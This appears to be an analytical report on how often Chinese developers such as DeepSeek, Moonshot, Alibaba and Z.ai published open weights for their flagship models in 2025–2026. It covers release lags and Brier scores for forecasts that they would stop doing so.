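DeepSeek also released downloadable weights for V3-0324 under the MIT licence in March 2025, but the model isn't in the table because it wasn't DeepSeek's best. By the company's own figures, it scored 68.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the original R1 scored 71.5%.

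In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 together with V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained to reason at greater length. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, found weights for both models on the day of the launch, each with 685 billion parameters and an MIT licence. DeepSeek (2025) had described Speciale as "API-only for now" in the announcement, which a forecaster could reasonably have taken as a first case of withholding, but the phrase evidently meant that Speciale was missing from DeepSeek's app and website. DeepSeek planned to switch off API access to Speciale on 15 December, so downloaded copies would outlast the company's own service.

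DeepSeek then launched no new flagship for 144 days. On 24 April 2026, it launched V4 and announced the API and open weights together for both V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026).

DeepSeek replaced these previews with official versions in two steps. It upgraded V4-Flash on 31 July and reported agent benchmark scores "far exceeding" those of the V4-Pro preview. The upgraded V4-Flash is not counted as a flagship and has no row in the table, because DeepSeek changed only the API, not its app or website, and told users that the official V4-Pro would follow soon. Liu (2026) did call it a flagship, in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*. Including it would only add another open release, since its weights were available by the time V4-Pro came out 13 days later, according to Willison.

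DeepSeek released the weights of V4-Pro-0813 at most a day after the model appeared on its API. Willison found the model on the API on 12 August, US time, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* gives 13 August as the date the weights were published on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing model weights. The launch notice from DeepSeek (2026), also dated 13 August, covers the API, the app and new prices, but not the weights.

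DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September (DeepSeek, 2026) and released its weights under the MIT licence the same day. DeepSeek had used the name "Flash" for its smaller tier, but this model counts as a flagship because the company reported benchmark results ahead of V4-Pro's and planned to send all V4-Pro requests to it from 14 September until a V4.1-Pro was ready. After users objected, DeepSeek kept V4-Pro running. It also released the October update's weights under the MIT licence on launch day, with download links in the announcement (DeepSeek, 2026).

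The possible exception is V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental model that accepted images. DeepSeek put it on the API on 21 August 2026 and retired it 20 days later, and it's unclear whether the company published its weights. DeepSeek said it only matched V4-Flash on text, so it was never the flagship and doesn't affect the count.

The drop from V4-Pro's 1.7 trillion parameters to V4.1-Flash's 552 billion in September is smaller than it looks. The 552 billion is DeepSeek's figure. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to running the model locally, lists another 196 billion in a lookup table called Engram, for 748 billion in all. DeepSeek may have left the table out of its headline figure because it can sit on an ordinary solid-state drive. V4-Pro itself grew from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion between April and August, and some of that increase may come from an added module, mentioned in NVIDIA's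 description, that speeds up text generation.

### Kimi K3's launch date, and the rest of Moonshot's record

Accounts of Kimi K3's launch date differ by a day, probably because of the time difference between Beijing and the United States. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) went online at 19:43 New York time on 16 July, which was already the morning of 17 July in Beijing. The main image in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* is filed under 16 July, and the British and American government testers also used that date, so the table does too.

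Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July, as promised, along with a technical report and some of its training software. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) confirms the date. The release lag was eleven days, or ten if counted from 17 July.

K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern. It arrived on the API on 23 October without weights, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, so the lag was at most 13 days. Moonshot made the model by training K3 further, so it should also have 2.8 trillion parameters.

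On launch day, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Willison noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had previously scored so well against the frontier.

Kimi K1.5, Moonshot's first model in the table, is its only closed one. It launched in the same month as R1, and Moonshot never published the weights. Every Moonshot flagship since K2 has been open. K2.7-Code is also on Moonshot's Hugging Face page, but the table leaves it out because it's a coding model.

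### The other six developers

Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. Its four closed models in the table are all "Max" models. Three of its four open models are from lower tiers, though each was Alibaba's best or close to it at the time. The fourth, Qwen3.8-Max, is the first Max model in the table with open weights. Xinhua reported on 29 July 2026 that Alibaba had shown a preview of Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter system, and promised to release its weights. If the public could use that preview, the launch date should move from 3 August to July, but the model would still count as open. The table lists no Alibaba model between Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, and adding an API-only Max model there would lower Alibaba's share of open models from 50% to 44%.

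Z.ai and MiniMax released the weights of every flagship model counted here. The website 4o4-ai, summarising one of Willison's posts, lists GLM-5.1 (754 billion parameters) and Kimi K2.6 (1.1 trillion) among the large open-weight models available in April 2026. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are also open, but the shares exclude them because the time between launch and weight release isn't established for either. Counting both as open within 90 days would raise the seven-developer share from 73% to 74%.

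Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 in mid-March 2025 and published the weights on 30 June, about 106 days later. The 90-day rule therefore counts the model as withheld, although it marked the turn to openness that Meinhardt and colleagues describe. With a 120-day limit, Baidu would have one open flagship out of four, and the seven-developer share would be 75%. The later Ernie flagships in the table stayed closed.

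In 2025, Tencent published the weights of smaller models but kept its best models on its own servers. In April 2026, it released a preview of HY3 with weights. HY3 is the least certain entry in either table. If it turned out to be closed, the seven-developer share would be 70%.

ByteDance has also published a smaller model, Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters. Its Doubao flagships have all been closed.

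The table covers only eight developers, so it leaves out some heavily used models. Liu lists the five models with the most traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. MiMo-V2.5, made by the phone company Xiaomi, was first. The other four were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Tencent's HY3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The share opened within 90 days

Each cell gives the number of flagships opened within 90 days, out of the number launched in that half-year. The first period starts on 20 January 2025 and the last ends on 5 December 2026. No flagship in the table was still within its 90-day window.

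| Developer | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | Late 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Moonshot | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Alibaba | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Z.ai | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | – | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| MiniMax | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | – | 5 of 5 (100%) |
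| Baidu | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | – | – | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Tencent | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| These seven | 4 of 10 (40%) | 13 of 17 (76%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| ByteDance | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| All eight | 4 of 13 (31%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 32 of 49 (65%) |

The 100% figure for late 2026 probably overstates their openness, because only three companies have models that count in that period. If Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance each launched one closed flagship after June, the eight-developer share for the half-year would be 6 of 9, or 67%, slightly below the level of early 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are a safer guide to the trend because they have models in all four periods. Together they released the weights of 3 of 5 models in early 2025, 8 of 9 in late 2025, 4 of 6 in early 2026 and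 6 of 6 in late 2026. Both of the models withheld in early 2026 were Alibaba's.

Companies that release often also count for more. DeepSeek supplies almost a quarter of the seven-developer total, partly because it puts out so many dated updates. Weighting each developer equally avoids this:

$$\frac{100 + 87.5 + 50 + 100 + 100 + 0 + 25}{7} \approx 66\%$$

Adding ByteDance's zero and dividing by eight gives 58%. Counting DeepSeek's updates as part of their main versions (R1, V3.1, V3.2, V4 and V4.1) is a less drastic correction. It turns ten rows into five and lowers the seven-developer share from 73% to 69%.

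The choice of companies affects the share more than any of this. The share is 31 of 36 (86%) for the five companies that Luong lists as China's top open labs, but 1 of 13 (8%) for Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. The base rate for "Chinese developers" can fall almost anywhere between 58% and 86% depending on the list of companies and the weighting, so anyone who uses one of these numbers in a forecast ought to name the companies it covers.

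### Where each developer stood in December 2026

- DeepSeek's best model was V4.1-Flash-1017, downloadable under the MIT licence. V4.1-Pro had not appeared by 13 November, the date of the latest entry in the change log.
- Moonshot's was Kimi K3.1 Pro, also downloadable. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called it the largest open model in the world.
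- Alibaba's was Qwen3.8-Max, with weights available under a custom licence.
- Z.ai's was GLM-5.3, which is open-weight. The delayed GLM-5.5 was still not out.
- MiniMax's latest text flagship in the table, M2.7, is open, but it dates from March and the company may well have replaced it since. The H3 model it launched in July generates video.
- Tencent's was probably HY3, with downloadable weights for at least the preview. Its successor was running late.
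- Baidu's latest flagship in the table is Ernie 5.0, which launched without weights in November 2025. The last flagship Baidu opened was Ernie 4.5.
- ByteDance was still keeping its Doubao flagships closed, as far as the public record goes. In October it added a light version of Doubao 2.1 to its own office software, as Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported, with no mention of weights.

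## How the predictions made after DeepSeek-R1 turned out

In March 2025, Dean Ball predicted that DeepSeek would stop open-sourcing its frontier models within "12 months, max". He was wrong. In the year from 23 March 2025, the start date in the Manifold market on his forecast, DeepSeek launched five flagship models and published the weights of each on launch day.

The last of the five, V3.2, came out on 1 December 2025, and DeepSeek released no new flagship in the remaining 112 days of Ball's year. On 23 March 2026, someone defending the forecast could therefore have argued that DeepSeek had already changed its policy but hadn't launched anything since. That argument no longer held after V4-Pro's open release 32 days later.

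Ball's reasons are harder to establish, because the two sentences that Mowshowitz copied into the market contain none. A year later, Ball gave a commercial reason for doubting that openness would last. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation in early March 2026 with Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, he said it wasn't "scalable" to hope that companies, including Chinese ones, would keep releasing models out of goodwill. In a post about Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reproduced, he turned to the state's role, saying he was "personally surprised" that Beijing still allowed open releases of models this good, given the risks. Either reason could have been behind the 2025 forecast, but he gave both after making it.

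In the July post, Ball also tried to explain why Beijing hadn't acted. He attributed about 75% of the inaction to "strategic blindness", meaning that Chinese leaders don't take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, and the rest to China's shortage of computing power for serving customers and its usual strategy of aggressive exports. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) points out that by then Ball headed strategic futures at OpenAI, which competes with these models. Ball's surprise suggests that, 16 months on, he still thought state intervention was the natural outcome.

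### Scoring "12 months, max"

A Brier score requires a yes-or-no claim, a probability *p* that it will come true, and an outcome *o*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The claim here is that DeepSeek would stop publishing the weights of its frontier models by 23 March 2026, and the outcome is 0. Ball gave no probability, so the scorer has to assign one. "Max" makes 12 months the outer limit, which suggests roughly 90%. But people often sound surer in a one-line remark than they are, so 60% is also defensible.

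$$B = (p - o)^2$$

$$\text{Read as 90\%: } (0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81 \qquad \text{Read as 60\%: } (0.6 - 0)^2 = 0.36$$

A coin-flip guess of 50% scores 0.25, so Ball did worse than a coin on either reading.

One miss is weak evidence about a forecaster, but better evidence about the view behind the forecast. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten will score 0.81 on the tenth and still average an excellent 0.09. But suppose that in March 2025 someone gave equal probability to Ball's view, read as a 90% chance of closure, and a status quo view that put the chance at 10%. What happened over the following year had a 10% chance under Ball's view and a 90% chance under the other, so this person should now be 90% confident in the status quo view. If Ball meant 60%, they should be only 69% confident.

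### Other forecasts with a deadline

None of the five forecasts below included a numerical probability either, and some had no explicit deadline, so the missing probabilities and deadlines are inferred from the wording.

In spring 2025, a trader in the Manifold market on Ball's forecast bought Ṁ250 of YES and wrote that the market would "def resolve yes" unless the state nationalised DeepSeek. The comment suggests a probability of about 95%. The trader was right, though the market needed only one open frontier model in two years to resolve YES.

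*AI #108* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reported that Baidu had launched Ernie 4.5 and X1 in March 2025 and planned to open-source them "within a few months". A company's promise about its own product deserves a high probability, say 90%, and "a few months" can be read as six. Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 on 30 June but never released those of X1. The forecast's Brier score is therefore 0.81 if the promise covered both models and 0.01 if it covered only Ernie 4.5.

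In October 2025, the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard within a year. A flat prediction in an annual list suggests about 70% confidence. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* argued that the margins had become tiny. R1 had scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition where OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%, so a lead might depend on who released a model last. The prediction excluded wins on narrow subtasks, so K3's first place for front-end coding doesn't count. On Artificial Analysis's general index, K3 came third in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was still three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 in late October.

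Lambert expected the list of well-known Chinese labs, then DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, to grow in 2026. In a passage Willison quoted on 6 November 2025, Lambert named Z.ai, Meituan and Ant Ling as candidates to "potentially join". His reason was that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to get close to the best open models. Z.ai did join, and Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, ranked it fifth in the world in July, ahead of Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

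Lambert was less accurate about the gap between open models and the American frontier. When Ball asked him in March 2026 whether it would widen in the near future, he answered "a hundred percent", citing data and talent as well as the computing power Ball had mentioned. Ball thought these advantages would compound. Four months later, Lambert estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to something like 3–5. If "a hundred percent" is read as 95% and "the near future" as six months, his forecast gets one of the worst possible scores.

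| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Assigned probability | Came true? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball: DeepSeek stops opening frontier models | Mar 2025 | Mar 2026 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Manifold trader: DeepSeek opens a frontier model | Spring 2025 | Mar 2027 | 95% | Yes | 0.003 |
| Baidu: Ernie 4.5 becomes open | Mar 2025 | Sep 2025 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| State of AI: a Chinese lab tops a major leaderboard | Oct 2025 | Oct 2026 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
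| Lambert: another Chinese lab becomes well known | Nov 2025 | Dec 2026 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Lambert: the gap to the American frontier widens | Mar 2026 | Sep 2026 | 95% | No | 0.90 |

Only the forecasts in the top three rows are about publishing weights. Their average score is 0.27, slightly worse than giving every outcome a 50% chance. If Ball's wording meant 60%, the average drops to 0.12, which is respectable. There are so few forecasts that whether they seem accurate as a group depends on how the scorer interprets that wording.

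### Forecasts without a usable deadline

Several of the best-known reactions to R1 can't be given a Brier score. Three days after its release, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Open-Source AI and the Future* (2025) that open frontier AI would stay relevant "for at least the foreseeable future". On 27 January, Clark (2025) went further in *Import AI 397*, writing that R1 meant AI proliferation was "guaranteed". Both claims look right so far, but neither was really a forecast about Chinese companies. FAI's prediction could have held even if China had banned open releases completely, because American open models could have kept it true. Clark's didn't depend on further Chinese releases, since nobody could recall the copies of R1.

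ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?* came out soon after R1 and argued more fully that Chinese developers would stop releasing their weights. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter, compared powerful open models to guns, which China doesn't let civilians buy. He doubted that Beijing would accept the uncontrolled spread of a model that let one person black out a city. But he didn't say when such a model would exist, and the article noted that the government saw benefits in open source "at least for now".

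In March 2025, by contrast, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan warned that China would flood the market with free models and wreck American companies' business. He called this "AI overproduction". In *AI #109*, Mowshowitz (2025) replied that American companies would keep their customers as long as their products were better. Mowshowitz described Ball's forecast as "more grounded in reality", but Srinivasan was more accurate on the narrow question of whether the Chinese releases would continue.

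In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Beijing starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and gradually merges the best researchers into one group. Open models barely feature, which *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticises. The scenario gives dates but no probability for each step. A scorer could assign 50% to each, but that earns a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the score would not show how accurate the scenario was.

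| Forecast | Made | Why it has no score |
|---|---|---|
| FAI: open frontier AI stays relevant | Jan 2025 | No deadline |
| Clark: proliferation is guaranteed | Jan 2025 | No deadline |
| ChinaTalk: Beijing won't accept dangerous open models | Early 2025 | No deadline or danger threshold |
| Srinivasan: free Chinese models ruin American AI companies | Mar 2025 | No deadline |
| *AI 2027*: Beijing starts nationalising AI research | Apr 2025 | No probability for the step |
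| Manifold: open AI stays at least a year behind | 2025 | Runs until 2030 |
| Ball: "fairly bearish in the next five years" on open source | Mar 2026 | Runs until 2031, with no agreed measure |
| Lambert: a year comes when many open-model efforts die | Mar 2026 | No year named |

These lists favor memorable predictions, so they are not a fair sample of what people expected in 2025. People remember Ball's phrase because it was short, contained a number and led Mowshowitz to open a prediction market. A forecast that DeepSeek would probably carry on as before would have scored well, but few people would have repeated it.

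Selective quotation can greatly distort the record of past forecasts. If 100 analysts made predictions in March 2025, 20 might have expected Chinese developers to start withholding weights and 80 might have expected them to keep releasing them. If people later quoted 40% of the first group's predictions but only 10% of the second group's less dramatic ones, they would quote eight of each. Someone who read only those quotations in 2026 would conclude that half of the analysts had expected developers to withhold weights, when only a fifth had. The quoted forecasts can therefore show which arguments failed, but not that experts as a group were wrong.

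### Wrong, early, or right about one company

As of December 2026, DeepSeek hadn't withheld the weights of any flagship model, so Ball's forecast is wrong. If DeepSeek withheld a flagship's weights in January 2027, the forecast would instead count as about ten months early. ChinaTalk's warning would then seem to have been right all along because it set no deadline, which is a good reason not to give undated warnings much credit.

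When a forecast hasn't come true, people can go on indefinitely saying it was just early. Webster illustrates this with an old professor's remark about American scholars who kept asking when China would democratise as it grew richer. The professor thought they might be waiting for Godot. Webster suspects that asking why Beijing hasn't yet barred open models could be the same kind of question, since it assumes that a ban was to be expected.

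There is a stronger case that State of AI's leaderboard forecast was early rather than wrong, since K3.1 Pro came so close. The *AI 2027* schedule is harder to judge because the first steps towards nationalisation could be secret. But in July 2026 Moonshot told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *On Kimi K3* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That plan would be odd if the company were about to be absorbed into a state project.

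Ball's forecast would have scored much better if it had been about Alibaba. Alibaba withheld Qwen3-Max well within the 12 months, so a 90% forecast that it would withhold a flagship that year would have scored 0.01. "Stop" would still have been the wrong word, because Alibaba already had a closed flagship when Ball made his forecast and later released the weights of others, so the commercial argument for closure was right about one company for part of the time.

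### Which reasons for closure failed

Of the predicted reasons for closure, fear of dissent has had the fairest test. ChinaTalk argued that open models, unlike operating systems, could spread information and power to the public in ways the state can't easily moderate or reverse. That has been true since R1 came out, because anyone with the weights can train away a model's political refusals. Beijing has still allowed nearly two years of open releases, so fear of dissent is a poor reason to expect closure. Webster thinks officials are justifiably confident in their other controls, because anyone trying to reach large numbers of people online in China must pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, whichever model they use. He adds that discontent strong enough to overwhelm those controls would threaten the Party with or without AI.

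No Chinese open model has clearly reached the level of dangerous capability that Schneider described. Mowshowitz judged K3 solidly behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, and cited a private security benchmark that put K3 close to the older GPT-5.5. Still, K3 shows that Beijing will tolerate some risk, since Mowshowitz found no sign that the model had safeguards against biological misuse.

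What happens at the next level depends on why Beijing allowed K3, and there are at least three accounts:

- Ball thinks Chinese leaders mostly don't see the danger. If so, they'd probably let a model like Mythos out as well, unless an accident changed their minds first.
- Lambert thinks the government follows the risks closely and has found none that matter yet. In that case it might block a more dangerous model before release.
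- A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little. Most people lack the computing power to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which has enough, already has better ones. This argument would weaken if an equally capable model could run on much cheaper hardware.

K3's release is consistent with all three, so forecasters can't tell from it which is right. Even if officials in Beijing became alarmed, they wouldn't have to impose a ban. Webster notes that they could instead require developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data or train models to refuse certain requests.

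Predictions about commercial pressure have had mixed results. Schneider expected China's big technology companies to offer DeepSeek money and computing power, and worried that this could pull it away from its ideals, as he thought Microsoft's money had done to OpenAI. Outside investors did arrive: Liang was briefing them by May 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, and Peng later reported a funding round of more than $12 billion. DeepSeek has published the weights of three flagship models since that briefing. Z.ai and MiniMax also kept publishing weights after they listed in Hong Kong, so answering to shareholders hasn't been enough to make them stop. These periods are still short, though, and investors may become less patient.

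Commercial pressure led some companies to release their weights. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024, but R1's success persuaded the company's leaders to release weights. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said that a company has to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". He also said that American customers don't accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu couldn't enter their market without open weights.

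Moonshot's experience with K3 exposes a weakness in the commercial case for withholding weights, which assumes that a company with a popular model will want all the customers for itself. Moonshot couldn't serve the customers it had, and Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launch. A week later it published the weights, which allowed outside hosts to serve the customers it had turned away. Alibaba had less need of outside hosts because it has its own cloud. Chinese media described a dispute there in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who placed more weight on API revenue. The commercial pressure to withhold weights therefore seems to depend on spare computing power, and a startup that acquired plenty of it could start to behave more like Alibaba.

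Nobody has yet tested the argument that Chinese companies will stop releasing weights once they reach the frontier. Ball thinks they publish weights partly because few people would pay for a Chinese model that is behind. Lambert, who has followed these labs for years, says most of them have a core strategy much like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and that they opened their models to get adoption, attention and feedback. On both accounts, a company with the world's best model would have less reason to give it away. The closest case so far is K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released within two weeks of launch. A company in first place might act differently, because customers would have no better model to buy. But if Li is right that Americans distrust a Chinese API whatever its quality, even the leading company would need open weights to reach them.

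## Late weights, missing reasoning models and missing technical reports

Weights can arrive late because the developer launches the model later than people expected, as DeepSeek did with V4, or because it sells access to the model before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A late launch is weak evidence of what the developer will do with the weights, though observers in 2026 took both kinds of delay as signs that developers were becoming less open.

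### The wait for DeepSeek V4

People first expected DeepSeek V4 around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, then in late February, then in early March. Tech Jacks Solutions called the three missed windows a pattern, though DeepSeek had never announced a date. On 3 March, *Latest open artifacts (#19)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) listed new flagships from DeepSeek's rivals Qwen, MiniMax, Z.ai, Ant Ling and StepFun. On 10 April, TechCentral.ie's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026) described V4 as "nowhere in sight". DeepSeek launched it two weeks later and published the weights the same day.

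Most of the reported explanations for the delay involved chips. Reuters, as summarised in *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, found that DeepSeek had given Huawei several weeks with a prerelease version but had given Nvidia and AMD no early access. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026) reports that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, also helped tune the model. DeepSeek didn't confirm rumours that it had trouble training V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster attributed the delay to the move to Chinese hardware.

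DeepSeek may also have been trying to improve V4. Trivium China judged in *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) that V4 clearly trailed the leading American models and might not beat its best Chinese rivals. Outsiders could not have told whether DeepSeek had been waiting for a more impressive result.

None of these explanations gives DeepSeek a reason to withhold the weights. A company that had decided to go API-only could have sold access to V4 as soon as the model was ready. A delay would be a sign of closure if a regulator were holding up the release, or if the company were arguing internally about whether to publish the weights, but no evidence of either emerged for V4.

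### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot AI said in its launch post that it introduced K3 before releasing the weights because it was working with inference partners (companies that run models for customers) and open-source maintainers to "align technical details". This explanation seems plausible, because Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 on OpenRouter when the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

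A developer could also delay releasing the weights to be the only seller for a while. If that was Moonshot's aim, it gained little, since it soon had more customers than it could serve.

Moonshot had published the weights of an earlier model, K2.7-Code, on 12 June, the day it released the model, according to Crypto Briefing's *Moonshot AI Ships Kimi K2.7-Code, an Open-Weight Coding Model*.

DeepSeek and Moonshot may have done much the same preparation at different times. DeepSeek let Huawei work on V4 before releasing it, so the model itself came out late. Moonshot launched its model first and finished the work with its partners afterward, so only the weights were late.

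### Have release lags grown?

Release lags grew during 2026 at Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, but not at DeepSeek.

| Flagship | Public launch | Weights | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | Same day | 0 days |
| GLM-5 | 11 Feb | Same day | 0 days |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16 Feb | Same day | 0 days |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Mid-March | By 13 Apr | About 4 weeks |
| GLM-5.1 | March | 7 Apr | At least 7 days |
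| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 Apr | Same day | 0 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 Jun | 16 Jun | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul | 27 Jul | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19 Jul (preview) | 12 Aug | 24 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 12 or 13 Aug | 13 Aug | At most 1 day |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug | Due 28 Aug, since published | 14 days if on time |
| Tencent Hy4 (preview) | 29 Aug | Same day | 0 days |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 Sep | Same day | 0 days |
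| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 Oct | 4 or 5 Nov | 12 or 13 days |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 Nov | Promised, no date | Still running |

Excluding GLM-5.4, the median lag for the Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai models in the table rose from zero in the first half of the year to about 13 days in the second. The models also grew, but that can't fully explain the longer lag, because DeepSeek published the weights of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on launch day.

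Qwen3.8-Max has the longest lag of the second half because its lag is counted from the preview. Willison was already using the model on 20 July, two weeks before its formal launch, and Forkast (2026) dates the release of the weights to 12 August. The lag from the formal launch was nine days.

Z.ai's lag has a different cause. On 14 August the company said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

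Two weeks gives defenders some time to fix what the model finds. Z.ai published the weights even though it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once they were out. The model card for *GLM-5.3* compares it with Kimi K3 and not the stronger K3.1 Pro, so the weights were probably out before 23 October, well within 90 days.

GLM-5.3's Chinese developer found and disclosed a dangerous capability, but still chose to delay releasing the weights briefly rather than withhold them. This is notable because the model came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted. Willison quotes a test by Anthropic's red team in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 had never done so.

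Z.ai made a vaguer promise for GLM-5.4, saying it would publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" but giving no date (quoted in Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026). Z.ai first sold access through its coding subscription, and by 2 December ByteDance's cloud service was also offering the model, according to Yicai's *GLM-5.4正式上线火山方舟* (2026). If Z.ai hasn't published the weights by 21 February 2027, GLM-5.4 will count as withheld.

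These dates also correct the earlier list of each developer's best model in December 2026. Z.ai's was GLM-5.4, and Tencent's was probably the Hy4 preview. The flagship count gains four open models (GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, the final Hy3 and the Hy4 preview) and one withheld model, Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba kept closed in May. The open share across the seven developers becomes 36 of 49, still 73%.

### The spring 2026 "pause"

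In early April 2026, AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* named six models whose developers were all supposedly promising to release the weights soon, after more work on the model. It suggested regulatory pressure, a change of commercial strategy or a coordinated instruction as possible explanations. When MiniMax launched M2.7 in March, *MiniMax’s M2.7 model competes with Gemini and Opus* had already relayed VentureBeat's view that Chinese startups might be moving to proprietary models, with Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo as the earlier example.

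The AI Productivity article emphasized the developers' "near-identical wording" but didn't quote any of them. Its strongest evidence is therefore the list of models, which soon went out of date.

| Model | Developer | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | Out on 7 April |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | Out by 13 April |
| Qwen3.6 | Alibaba | Smaller versions out in April, Max version API-only |
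| GLM-5V-Turbo | Z.ai | Still closed in mid-June |
| GLM-5-Turbo | Z.ai | No confirmed release |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi | No confirmed release |

CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026) reported the M2.7 release a week after Z.ai open-sourced GLM-5.1. The two Turbo models were side products, so their absence is weaker evidence of Z.ai's policy than GLM-5.1's release. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which weren't on the list, launched open flagship models before the end of April.

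Alibaba is the exception. It kept its best Qwen3.6 model closed, as it had done with earlier Max models. It also released Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April and reported that the model beat the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, its previous open flagship, on all major coding benchmarks.

Observers had noticed something real, which was that several companies had begun to launch first and publish later. But once they do that, some of the delays will overlap by chance. Suppose four developers each launch a flagship every 60 days and hold its weights for 20 days. Each then has an unpublished flagship a third of the time, and if their schedules are independent,

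$$P(\text{at least three at once}) = 4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4 \approx 11\%$$

At least three of the four would then seem to be withholding weights together on about 40 days a year, even without any instruction from Beijing. Such an overlap would be stronger evidence of an instruction if the delays also lasted much longer than usual.

### Promised reasoning models

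The clearest unkept promise was Alibaba's. In February 2025, it previewed QwQ-Max, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Max, and said it would publish the weights of both under the Apache 2.0 licence. It seems never to have published either. In March, it released QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model. In April, it launched the open Qwen3 models, which could either answer quickly or reason at length, so QwQ-Max may have become obsolete. Alibaba may also have decided that its Max models were worth more as a paid service.

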